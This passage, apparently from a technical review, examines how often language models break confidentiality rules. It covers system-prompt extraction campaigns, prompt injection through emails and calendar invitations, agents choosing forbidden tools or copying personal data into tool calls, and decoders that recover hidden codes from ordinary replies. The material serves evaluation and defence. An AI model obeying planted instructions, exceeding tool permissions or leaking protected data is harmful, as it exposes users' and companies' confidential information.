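Counting refusals can also understate how much a rule harms legitimate users. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) found in *Gandalf the Red* that defences written into the system prompt can make answers worse without producing any refusal. For example, an HR manager might get a shorter, vaguer summary of the payroll without knowing that the rule was the cause.

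### When "allow or refuse" is too coarse

If the engineer asks for a write-up of the sales budget, the right reply includes the total but leaves out individual salaries, so neither "allow" nor "refuse" describes it.

Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a test around such requests in *Contextual Candour*. They wrote synthetic company records in eight layers, from public descriptions to board decisions. An intern may see one layer, an analyst three, a department manager six and an executive all eight. The model receives the whole record, the user's role and a question, such as what comes next in the hiring plan. The acceptable amount of detail in the answer depends on the role.

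One tested system had a gate, a trained classifier that either refuses a question or passes it to an ordinary model. With the gate, three open models disclosed forbidden facts in 57% to 63% of the company cases and 50% to 54% of cases in a similar test with medical records. Once the gate let a question through, nothing limited the detail in the answer.

Those rates partly reflect how the researchers trained the gate. They labeled a question for refusal only when it contained certain sensitive words and the user lacked the necessary access, so the gate learned to pass many questions whose answers were partly forbidden. The result is good evidence against using a yes-or-no decision for such questions, but we can infer little from it about a plain request for Ana's salary, where the whole answer is forbidden.

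Stronger models did better without a gate. GPT-5.1, with the policy in its prompt, disclosed forbidden facts in 18% of company cases and 27% of medical ones. Qwen-2.5-14B, a much smaller model trained to match its level of detail to the user's role, did so in 6% and 10%. Of its remaining leaks in the medical test, 72% were approximations, 23% were paraphrases and 5% were exact, so a detector that recognised only exact disclosures would have missed 95% of them.

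Srivastav and colleagues count a response as appropriate only if it is both correct and free of leaks. This prevents a model from scoring well by giving vague or false answers. Their roles are nested, so each role may see everything the one below it may see. They did not test policies like salary permissions, where two engineers of the same rank may each see a record that the other may not.

### Four populations of requests

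The staff assistant receives requests from sources with very different aims, and each needs its own test set:

- Entitled users ask for figures they may have. The main error to count is wrongful refusal.
- Ordinary users sometimes ask for too much, out of curiosity or by accident, and accept a refusal.
- Direct attackers want a forbidden figure and try to get around the rule.
- Documents can carry injected text. The person using the assistant may be an entitled HR manager, while the disclosure reaches whoever planted the text.

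A single rate over all four depends heavily on the mix. Fazlija and colleagues used equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests. Llama 3.3 responded correctly to 97.5% of the permitted ones and 24.1% of the forbidden ones, while GPT-4o scored 83.9% and 57.6%. Reweighting those results for a workplace where only 5% of requests are forbidden reverses the ranking:

| Share of requests that are forbidden | GPT-4o, correct overall | Llama 3.3, correct overall |
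|---|---|---|
| 50%, as tested | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 93.9% |

Llama 3.3 has the better score in the second row, even though it mishandled three in four forbidden requests. Someone who picks a model by its pooled score could therefore choose the one that discloses more.

The failure rate also depends on the kind of forbidden request. A version of Qwen responded correctly to 35% of forbidden requests overall, but to only 14% of those that imitated the format of the system prompt to support a false identity. A test that uses only polite, curious requests is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker could achieve.

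The denominator of a failure rate should include only exposures, meaning requests for which the context contains data that the requester may not see. In the company test by Srivastav and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-14B with only the policy prompt leaked in 46.5% of cases. However, a quarter of all test cases came from executives, who were allowed to see everything. Without them, the rate is about 62%. Counting HR managers' questions would lower the staff assistant's failure rate in the same way.

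### Responses, sessions and attackers

Suppose testers run 200 sessions of ten responses each and find 20 disclosure failures. The failure rate per response is 1%. The share of sessions with a failure is 10% if the failures occur in 20 different sessions, but only 1% if they all occur in two. The statement "the assistant fails 1% of the time" could describe either case.

The rate per attacker is the share of attackers who succeed at least once within a fixed number of tries, k. Pfister and colleagues report its complement, the share of attackers who never succeed, and the share of ordinary users' sessions in which nothing is blocked. They model attackers and ordinary users separately because an attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt.

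A company may also care how many of its 40 salaries ever leak. *It Takes Two* (2026) measures something similar for personal details that a model holds while working through a series of tasks. After 48 tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, had leaked about 26% of the details at least once.

### What repeated tries do to a small rate

If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

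P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.1%, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1% in ten tries, 9.5% in 100, and 63% in 1,000. An attacker can automate 1,000 tries unless the application limits the number.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that "success in k tries" can mean success in at least one try or in all of them. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. For a confidential salary, the chance of at least one success is the relevant measure, because a single success reveals it.

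The formula assumes that every try has the same probability of success and that no try affects another. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, relax the first assumption by giving each request i its own probability p_i. The overall rate is then the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all requests. Two invented systems with the same average show how much this can matter:

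| Test | System A: fails 1% of the time on every prompt | System B: always fails on 1% of prompts, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, once | 1% | 1% |
| The same random prompt, ten times | 9.6% | 1% |
| Ten different random prompts | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| A prompt that has already worked, once more | 1% | 100% |

System B looks safer when each prompt is repeated ten times, but once one employee finds a wording that works on it, everyone she tells can use that wording too. A model that uses greedy decoding behaves like system B.

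Real results usually fall between the two. For the trained model in OpenAI's test with human attackers, the formula predicts success on about 19% of tasks, but the actual figure was 11.7%. Differences between tasks in difficulty or number of attempts would produce a gap in this direction.

The success rate for one try can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues compared two methods of getting GPT-4.1-mini to comply with harmful requests, and the method with the lower success rate on one try had the higher rate by the 15th try. They predicted the success rate for 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request, with an average error of under two percentage points. The prediction holds only for the same attack method, model, detector and kind of request.

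Repeated tries also need to be able to produce different responses. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent each request 100 times with identical text to a model with its randomness turned off, so the replies differed only because of small irregularities in how the server processed requests. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries, which exposes this problem.

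The remaining assumption, that no try affects another, fails whenever an attacker learns from the replies. *AgentRedBench* (2026) measures the effects of repeated tries and learning separately, using AI agents that work with business software. Extra tries raised the attackers' success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single try, and letting them adapt to feedback added another 8.3 points. The comparison covered only 96 cases, so the 8.3-point figure is rough.

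## How often instructed models have disclosed protected data

Published figures for how often models break rules about protected data range from almost zero to 99%. Researchers have counted different things, from single replies to whole products, and some tried much harder than others to make the model fail.

### Models that ever gave up a secret

The broadest test, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), covers the 363 text models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October 2026. OpenRouter offers models from many companies through one interface. Each model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order to protect it. The order prohibited revealing the code through translations, riddles or games, and confirming or denying guesses. Security researchers call a planted value like this a canary, and its only use is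 that anyone can recognise it in a reply.

The attacker in this project, which the researchers call NEVAN, was an AI agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. It could react to refusals, switch languages and hold longer conversations, although most attempts were a single message. Once a model disclosed the code, the agent moved on to the models that had not.

| Outcome | Models |
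|---|---|
| Disclosed the code at least once | 296 |
| Answered, but never disclosed the code | 50 |
| Could not be tested, for example because it was no longer available | 17 |

Of the models in the catalogue, 82% disclosed the code, or 86% of the 346 that the agent could test. These percentages count every model that disclosed the code at least once, whether in reply to the first message or late in the campaign. Calculating a failure rate per request would require the number of attempts on every model, which is in a log that the researchers plan to publish once a journal accepts the paper.

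Two stages of the campaign come closer to giving a disclosure rate. The opening attack was a single message asking for a translation, and 116 models, about a third of those the agent could test, disclosed the code in reply. Near the end, the researcher and the agent concentrated on models that had withstood every earlier attack. They obtained the code once in 2,723 conversations with 68 models, a rate of 0.04%. The rule and the code were the same in both stages, but the opening attack was tried on weak and strong models alike.

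A fixed list of attacks would have missed some of the models that disclosed the code in this campaign. The researchers' prepared attacks, and others the agent ran alongside them, extracted the code from 234 models. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours, devising its own variations, and got the code from 59 more. Without this second stage, the measured disclosure rate would have been 68% of testable models instead of 86%.

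The researchers counted a disclosure only if the full code appeared in a reply. This criterion excludes partial and encoded disclosures, though they were not entirely strict about it, since one published example has the code in capitals. The count includes replies in which the model recognised the attack. One model refused a fake audit request but quoted the code while explaining what it would not reveal. The staff assistant would make the same mistake if it told the engineer, "I can't tell you that Ana earns 61,000."

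### Applications that leaked their instructions

Yang and colleagues tested whether 1,200 live applications would leak their system prompts. They chose 200 from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They took attack messages from open security communities and sent each one ten times. Overall, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their prompts, and the rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms.

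Because the real system prompts were hidden, the researchers had to determine whether the applications had leaked them or made up the text. They asked the developers they could reach. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content came back in at least seven of the ten repeats and two researchers agreed that it was a leak. This threshold excludes applications that leak only occasionally. It also means that many of the successful messages worked most of the time, so an attacker who found one could have reused or shared it.

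Every leaked system prompt revealed how its application worked, but only a small share exposed confidential data. Material from a knowledge base appeared in 4.7% of them, the developer's personal details in 2.9%, and credentials such as API keys, which give access to paid services, in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. One of these was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the system prompt. Few applications disclosed anything as sensitive as a payroll, presumably because few developers had put such data in the prompt, not because the models gave it special protection.

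### What the protective instructions changed

About 52% of the leaking applications had system prompts that included instructions not to reveal the prompt. This percentage alone cannot show whether the instructions made a difference. The researchers could read only the prompts that leaked, so they could not determine how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had such instructions.

The missing percentage can change the conclusion completely. If 52% of the 1,064 leaking applications had protective instructions, that is about 553 applications with them and 511 without. Three assumptions about the other 136 give these leak rates:

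| Share of non-leaking applications with protective instructions | Leak rate with instructions | Leak rate without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% |
| 52% | 89% | 89% |
| All | 80% | 100% |

The data are therefore consistent with the instructions helping, having no effect or even doing harm. Even on the assumption most favourable to the instructions, 80% of the applications that had them leaked, so the true percentage is at least that high. Knowing the exact figure would still not establish how much the instructions help, because developers who write them may also choose different models or have different kinds of prompts.

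Two smaller studies used a better test of a rule's effect, sending the same requests to the same model with and without the rule.

#### Choosing forbidden tools

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested agents that choose from a large set of tools. Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its permissions. For example, an agent with access to analytics tools might receive a request that calls for a payment tool. Each task was run under three conditions. In the first, the agent saw 71 to 182 tools, some of them forbidden, and no rule about which to use. In the second, it also received a list of the allowed tools and an instruction to use no others. In the third, software removed the forbidden tools before the agent saw the tools.

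| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no rule | With the rule | With forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The rule reduced violations by 94% for Llama but only 24% for Qwen, although both are small open models of about the same size. Their 95% confidence intervals with the rule are far apart, at 1.8% to 7.7% for Llama and 30.5% to 43.9% for Qwen, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. Any model would score the zeros in the last column, because software outside the model blocks the forbidden calls.

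The rule's effect also varied with the type of request. When the user claimed a senior position and demanded an exception, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool in 96% of tasks without the rule and 22% with it. When a request implied a forbidden action without naming it, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 52% of tasks without the rule and 58% with it. The difference is only three tasks in 50, so the rule may have had no effect on these requests.

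A serious limitation of these rates is that Uppala's setup forced the model to choose a tool. It could not decline an improper request, so it could obey the rule only by picking a permitted tool that did not do the job. In a second experiment, Uppala let models choose no tool and included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rule in place, Haiku called no tool in 99% of these cases, so it chose a forbidden tool at most once. Qwen called no tool in 35% and Llama in 13%. The tasks differed from those in the main experiment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forcing a choice overstated how often Haiku would break the rule in an application that lets it refuse.

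However, Haiku's restraint may partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools, since it completed only 19% of the permitted tasks in the same experiment. Llama, which followed instructions most often of any model when it had to choose, called some tool in 87% of the impossible requests, but Uppala does not report how many of those tools were forbidden.

A model that chooses a forbidden tool has also not yet disclosed anything. In the staff assistant, the equivalent would be searching the payroll database on behalf of an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. The engineer would learn a salary only if the database returned it and the model included it in the reply.

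#### Copying personal data into a tool call

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, measured whether an agent disclosed the protected data itself. The agent had a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation in its context and had to prepare a product offer by filling in the fields of a tool call. In most sessions, a memo in the prompt claimed that the personal details were compulsory, with pressure ranging from a request to an order from a supposed compliance chief. The rule protecting the data also varied in strength. Five models each went through all 24 combinations once, for a total of 120 sessions. A session counted as a disclosure failure if at least one of the four values appeared in the tool call.

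With a rule in the prompt, the models disclosed data in 40 of 90 sessions, or 44%. The combined results fall steadily as the rule gets stricter, but splitting them by developer changes the picture:

| Rule in the prompt | All five models | Two DeepSeek models | Three Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
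| Do not send these four fields | 14 of 30 | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| As above, and the rule outranks any memo | 8 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

The whole improvement came from the DeepSeek models, which went from always disclosing the data to never disclosing it. The Claude models disclosed it as many times under the strictest rule as with no rule. A developer who tested the wording on one company's models and then switched to another's could therefore lose all of its apparent protection.

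Each model had only six sessions at each level of strictness, and all sessions used the same task. The prompt put the rule, the customer's details and the memo in a single labeled block of text, so the models had no separate system message to rank above the memo. Models trained to prioritize the system role might do better in a normal application.

Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed data in 5 of its 24 sessions (21%). In ten of the others, the researchers could not extract a usable tool call from its response, and they counted those sessions as free of disclosure. Without those ten, the rate was 36% (5 of 14).

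When a rule failed, the model usually disclosed most of the protected values. The 60 sessions with a disclosure contained 195 of them, an average of 3.25 out of a possible four per session. For the staff assistant, this is a reason to record how many salaries each failure reveals as well as how many failures occur. The DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions, and a keyword search of their responses found no wording that acknowledged an exception to the rule. An administrator who read only the agent's explanations would have missed all 26. The researchers captured every tool call on their own computer, so no data reached an outside recipient. An application could still have blocked the calls.

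### Disclosure without an attacker

A rule can fail often even when nobody tries to get around it. Srivastav and colleagues tested graduated disclosure with users who asked ordinary work questions and an application that told the model each user's true role. They gave three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters the policy in their prompts, without special training. The models disclosed forbidden facts in 43% to 49% of the company cases and 45% to 58% of the medical ones. Those rates are close to the 44% that Dong and colleagues found when most of their prompts included a misleading memo.

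Much of this is because the questions required answers that included some facts and left out others, which is harder than refusing outright. The scoring was also broader, since a judge model counted paraphrases and approximations as well as exact values. Model strength matters too, since GPT-5.1 disclosed much less with the policy in its prompt.

Gemma-3-12B had the highest disclosure rate on the company records, 49%, but only 34% of its answers were factually correct. These models' disclosures were not a result of being especially helpful, since a weak model can reveal what it should withhold and still fail to answer the question.

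*Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) compared models that held a secret on their own with models connected to a tool, and found that the connection itself could increase disclosure even without an attack. A developer who tests the salary rule in a plain chat window therefore needs to test it again after connecting the assistant to email and file storage.

### From 99% to zero in planted documents

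Evertz and colleagues also tried 14 kinds of attack on ten agents, which they built from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and connected to combinations of tools such as email and cloud storage. Every agent disclosed the secret under at least one kind of attack.

In one demonstration, researchers told an agent to keep passwords secret and put a four-digit password in a document in the user's cloud storage. The user then asked the agent to summarise an email from an attacker. Hidden instructions in the email made the agent find the document and send the password to the attacker. The researchers ran this test 100 times each with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the attack succeeded in 99% of runs. The other two runs failed because the agent used a tool incorrectly, not because it followed the instruction to keep passwords secret.

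That figure describes one example attack on models from 2024, so it is not a guide to current products. In the 2026 tests by McCauley and colleagues, some models kept to their disclosure restrictions despite every planted instruction, while others broke them in response to most of the instructions.

### Whether a random code can stand in for a salary

Both NEVAN and *Whispers in the Machine* used a meaningless secret, but the two teams draw nearly opposite lessons from it. Evertz and colleagues treat the secret string as a minimum test, because a system that cannot protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect more complicated information. Serpa and colleagues warn that a model that gives away a random code might still protect a credit card number, because recognisably sensitive content may trigger safeguards that a random code does not.

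A salary can leak in more ways than a code, since a model can reveal it by rounding it, comparing it with an average or using it in a budget. The salary rule also has exceptions that an attacker can exploit. A model could protect the code in NEVAN by refusing everyone, because nobody was entitled to it. The staff assistant has to give salaries to HR managers, so it must tell real managers from impostors. However, a model may have learned in training that pay is private, which could make it more likely to protect a salary than a code of 16 random characters.

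The study by Dong and colleagues offers some evidence that models disclose meaningful data, because its models revealed income and gender, which are recognisably personal, in 44% of sessions with a rule. Serpa and colleagues suggest repeating the NEVAN campaign with meaningful secrets, but nobody has done so yet. For now, their 82% figure is evidence that models will break an explicit rule under pressure, but it is a poor estimate of how many would reveal meaningful secrets such as a salary.

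### Rules that held

The 50 models that never disclosed the code in NEVAN include many of the newest in the catalogue, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. In some product lines, an older version disclosed the code and a newer one did not, as with Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

Newer models aren't always safer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 kept the code secret, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which came between them, all disclosed it. Price and size seem to matter as well as age, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash are recent but both disclosed the code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also powered the attacker, so a stronger attacker might have extracted the code from some of the remaining 50.

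Some of the 50 models that withstood the campaign could still have failure rates that would matter to a company with thousands of requests a day. The late stage of the campaign averaged about 40 conversations per model. If conversations were independent, a model that disclosed the code in 5% of them would have about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of getting through 40 without a failure. Still, the 50 models withstood everything that had worked on the other 296, which is evidence that the two groups differ.

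In tests by McCauley and colleagues that used prepared requests, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 each followed disclosure rules despite a user's request in more than 95% of cases. All three still disclosed the code in NEVAN. The results are compatible because NEVAN's attacker could keep trying. A supplier could truthfully quote the high compliance figure for a model that Serpa and colleagues list as having leaked.

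### What incidents can prove

Serpa and colleagues list several reported attacks on real products. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden text in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini delete events, send spam and switch on smart-home devices when the user asked only what was on the calendar. In EchoLeak, another 2025 case, an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential files to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of the inbox. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

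Both cases show that the danger is real, because a particular product could fail in that way at that time, but they don't show how often such failures happen. Nobody knows how many similar invitations or emails would have failed, and researchers tend to publish the attacks that worked. Knowing that a fix stops one message is also weak evidence that it would stop the next.

Incident reports occasionally include the number of failed attempts, as with Freysa, a public contest in 2024 in which an AI agent guarded a cash prize under a rule never to transfer it. The rule covered an action rather than a disclosure, but the contest shows how one event can produce several failure rates. After 481 failed messages from 195 participants, message 482 got the agent to transfer all $47,000. The agent therefore failed on one of 482 messages (0.2%), against about one of 195 participants (0.5%), and lost the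 only prize (100%). The owner of the prize would care most about the last figure. Even the 0.2% is an unreliable estimate, because the contest ended at its first success and later participants could learn from earlier failures.

### One model, four results

Differences between models explain some of the spread in the published figures, but a single model can also get very different results. Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in three of the studies:

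| Test | What counted as a failure | Result for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serpa and colleagues | The code in any reply during the campaign | Failed at least once |
| Uppala, tool choice forced | A forbidden tool in one of 200 tempting tasks | 11.5% |
| Uppala, free to choose no tool | Any tool call for a request that permitted tools could not satisfy | 1% |
| Dong and colleagues, with a rule | A personal value in the tool call | 5 of 18 sessions (28%) |

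Serpa and colleagues allowed repeated attempts and stopped at the first success. Their result therefore shows only whether any attempt succeeded, which depends on how long the attacker kept trying.

The other three results are rates, but they cover different kinds of requests. Uppala wrote the 200 tasks so that a forbidden tool would be the most relevant one, which makes 11.5% a rate among hard cases that would be far less common in ordinary work. The 1% comes from requests without that design, in a setup where doing nothing was an acceptable response. In the test by Dong and colleagues, the model had to fill in a form with fields for the forbidden details, and it could complete its legitimate task while breaking the rule. This is a subtler test than a request for something forbidden, because the model never has to choose whether to refuse.

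The same differences would affect any figure for the staff assistant. If the engineer asks directly for Ana's salary, the model can recognise the request and decline it. If he asks it to fill in a budget form with a column for individual pay, the model can break the salary rule while doing a routine job. With the same model and rule, a supplier testing only direct requests could report a disclosure rate near zero, while a researcher testing only the form could report one near 50%.

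## Recovering a secret from answers that do not state it

The failure rates in the previous section count disclosures visible in a reply or a tool call. But a reply can obey the rule against stating the secret and still depend on it. Someone who collects enough of these replies can sometimes work out the secret.

### A number that never appears

Suppose a system prompt contains the two-digit code 42 and an order to keep it secret. A user asks for random numbers from 00 to 99, and the model supplies them but always leaves out 42. If the other 99 numbers are equally likely, each has only about a 0.004% chance of missing from 1,000 draws. So 42 will almost certainly be the only number missing, which reveals the code even though no single reply breaks the rule.

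Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, call this avoidance "suppression" and measure it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

P(secret) is the share of same-length numbers in the model's output that match the protected number. P(uniform) is the share expected if all numbers of that length were equally likely, which is 1% for two digits. A model scores 1 if it never produces the protected number and 0 if it produces it at the chance rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, which means the protected number made up about 0.37% of the two-digit numbers it produced.

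Real models favour certain numbers even when their prompt contains no secret. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of calls when also told not to pick 42. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculates such probabilities exactly for open models. Those trained to follow instructions almost never chose either end of the range, and they typically gave other multiples of ten no more than 12% of the probability they would have in a uniform choice.

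A missing 40 is therefore weak evidence of a secret, while three calls to GPT-4o without a 42 would be surprising (0.22³ ≈ 1%). An attacker has to compare the replies with the same model's replies when the secret is different. The suppression measure has the same problem for any single number, but averaging over many random secrets solves it. If a model's choices do not depend on the secret, a randomly drawn two-digit secret will match them 1% of the time, whichever numbers the model favours.

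### The predicate inference game

To define this kind of leak precisely, Fairoze and colleagues use a game about a predicate, which is a yes-or-no statement about the context. "Ana earns more than 60,000" is an example. The game has three steps:

1. A challenger draws a model and a context at random and keeps the context hidden.
2. The attacker sends k requests from a permitted set and reads the replies.
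3. The attacker guesses whether the predicate is true.

The permitted set can exclude every question about the secret, so the game also covers people who only ask for ordinary work. If the model satisfied non-interference, its replies would be equally likely whatever the secret was, and reading them would not help anyone guess it.

In her best strategy, the attacker writes her own contexts before the game, some in which the predicate is true and some in which it is false, and records how the same public model replies to each. During the game, she multiplies the probabilities of the replies she receives, once assuming the predicate is true and once assuming it is false, and picks the answer with the larger product.

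Small differences between replies can become strong evidence over many replies, because each reply multiplies the odds. Suppose 30% of replies are long when the predicate is true and 20% when it is false. One long reply multiplies the odds that the predicate is true by only 1.5. But if 30 out of 100 replies are long, the combined evidence favours "true" by about 17 to 1. Several predicates can then identify a number. Six are enough to pick out one of 41 possible salaries, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 64 values.

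### Recovering digits from eight models

Fairoze and colleagues ran a version of this game on eight commercial models. Each system prompt contained a random code of one, two, four or eight digits and an instruction not to reveal, hint at or encode it. In the main experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 codes for each combination of model and code length. For each code, they collected ten replies to each of 18 ordinary requests, such as requests for a list of numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. They then trained decoders, mostly small language models, to estimate the code from the replies, and tested them on replies held out from training.

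As a check, the researchers also asked each of the eight models for the code directly 20 times, using five fixed wordings. None of the 160 requests produced the code. This is weak evidence that the instruction was secure, because the requests were few and varied little. A model that disclosed the code 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of not disclosing it in 20 requests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both passed this check but disclosed a code to the persistent attacker in NEVAN.

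The decoders did much better than the direct requests. They recovered every two-digit test code from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where a random guess would be right 1% of the time. With four digits, they recovered the exact code 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 0.01% for a random guess. With eight digits, they got 41% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's individual digits right, against 10% for guessing. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoders did no better than chance on codes of four or more digits.

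These figures come from the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model and code length, and picking the best of many results tends to overstate the attack's success. The signal is unlikely to be due to chance, though, because decoders trained on shuffled codes learned almost nothing.

The two-digit result also depends on the decoder having trained on every code in the test, which is realistic because an attacker can easily practise on all 100 codes. With four digits, the decoders had seen hardly any of the test codes, so they must have learned a more general pattern. For Claude Opus 4.6, reaching 82% also required requests that built on the digits already recovered, while fixed requests reached 44%.

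The attack has several other conditions:

- The attacker needs to know which model the application uses, although decoders trained on one model partly worked on some others.
- The attacker must know the length of the secret.
- The instruction has to designate a particular value, because a general request for discretion gives the model no specific number to avoid.
- The attacker must first send many queries to the same model. The researchers used 10,000 for the full two-digit attack on Claude Opus 4.6, at a cost of about $134, and 200,000 for the adaptive four-digit attack, at about $5,000.

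The practice queries go to the public model, so the company that runs the target application never sees them. A daily limit on questions to the staff assistant would restrict only the last stage of the attack.

Other work provides some evidence that ordinary replies can leak hidden context. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports success rates of up to 80% with harmless queries to models that process both images and text. Refusals can also leak information. Serpa and colleagues probed three models and found that two were more likely to refuse a harmless request when it contained part of the secret. Fairoze and colleagues also tested an active attack, in which injected instructions made two AI agents hide a Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of their replies.

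### When stronger wording leaks more

The researchers then changed the wording of the instruction without retraining the decoders. The table gives the share of digits they recovered from two-digit codes, where chance is 0.1:

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.683 |
| Standard order, used to train the decoders | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.703 |
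| One short sentence | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.695 |
| Note in a memory file | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.656 |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most emphatic wording made the code easiest to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such trend, because it avoided the code almost completely whatever the wording.

The decoders were trained only on replies given under the standard order, so some of the low scores may mean that the signal changed form rather than disappeared. That can't explain why they scored higher under the formal policy than under the wording they were trained on. But the comparison used only ten codes and one training run, and the instructions differed in length and format as well as emphasis.

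Suppression probably explains part of the leak. Across the eight models, the ranking by suppression almost matched the ranking by leakage, with a correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 even though its suppression score was lower (0.63 against 0.69).

Wording the salary rule more emphatically could prevent many open disclosures, since models in the tests by McCauley and colleagues followed more detailed rules more often than plain ones. It could also make the remaining replies more informative to a patient attacker. Weakening the rule to reduce suppression would still usually do more harm than good, because an open disclosure takes only one question and no training data.

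### Signals outside the numbers

A filter that removes numbers from replies would not remove every clue to the secret. Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots. They deleted every digit from the replies before running the decoders on them. The best decoder for each model still identified the secret in 26% to 79% of test cases, compared with 10% by chance. The most useful feature was the length of the reply for GPT-5.4 and a numerical summary of the text's meaning for Claude Opus 4.6.

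A one-digit secret has only ten possible values, and the decoders' practice examples covered all of them. In the main experiment, open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about two-digit codes. The signal in everyday text may therefore be strong enough to distinguish ten values but not a hundred.

The researchers also tried to infer personal facts from ordinary writing. They used the CIMemories benchmark, which *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes as pairing synthetic user profiles with tasks such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Claude Opus 4.6 received a random selection from 15 facts about one fictional person and completed a task. A decoder then predicted from the text whether a given fact had been in the context.

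| Method | Facts present that it detected | Facts absent that it wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 63.8% | 31.9% |
| Model judge looking for explicit mentions | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| Trained decoder, set to the judge's false-alarm rate | 14.0% | 2.4% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the decoder detected 1.7 times as many facts as the judge. From one email, it correctly inferred that one fact in the context was that the person had read two books about adoption, which the email never mentioned. But the text openly stated some of the facts it detected, so its score does not measure hidden leakage alone. The test also covered only one profile, and the decoder had to detect whether a fact was present, not recover its content. Detecting presence would not help the engineer, who already knows that the staff assistant holds Ana's salary and wants the figure.

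### Stories that give away a word

Holtzman and West's *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found a similar leak without training a decoder. Seven models were each given a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories. A second copy of the model then read two stories with different secrets and had to choose which one was written with a given secret word, where random guessing would be right half the time. In another test, the copy read one story and had up to 20 guesses to name its secret word.

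| Model | Right choice, told not to reveal the word | Right choice, told to avoid all associations | Word named, told not to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
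| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Under the ordinary instruction, five of the seven models wrote stories that other copies of the same model matched to the right secret word 64% to 79% of the time. The clues were in the stories' themes. For example, when the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* that irrelevant details in a prompt influence what models write, even when those details are not secret. Instructions not to reveal the word reduced the effect for most of the models that Holtzman and West compared, but not for Claude Opus 4.6, whose stories were equally easy to match whether or not it had the instruction.

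#### Why a wrong guess can be informative

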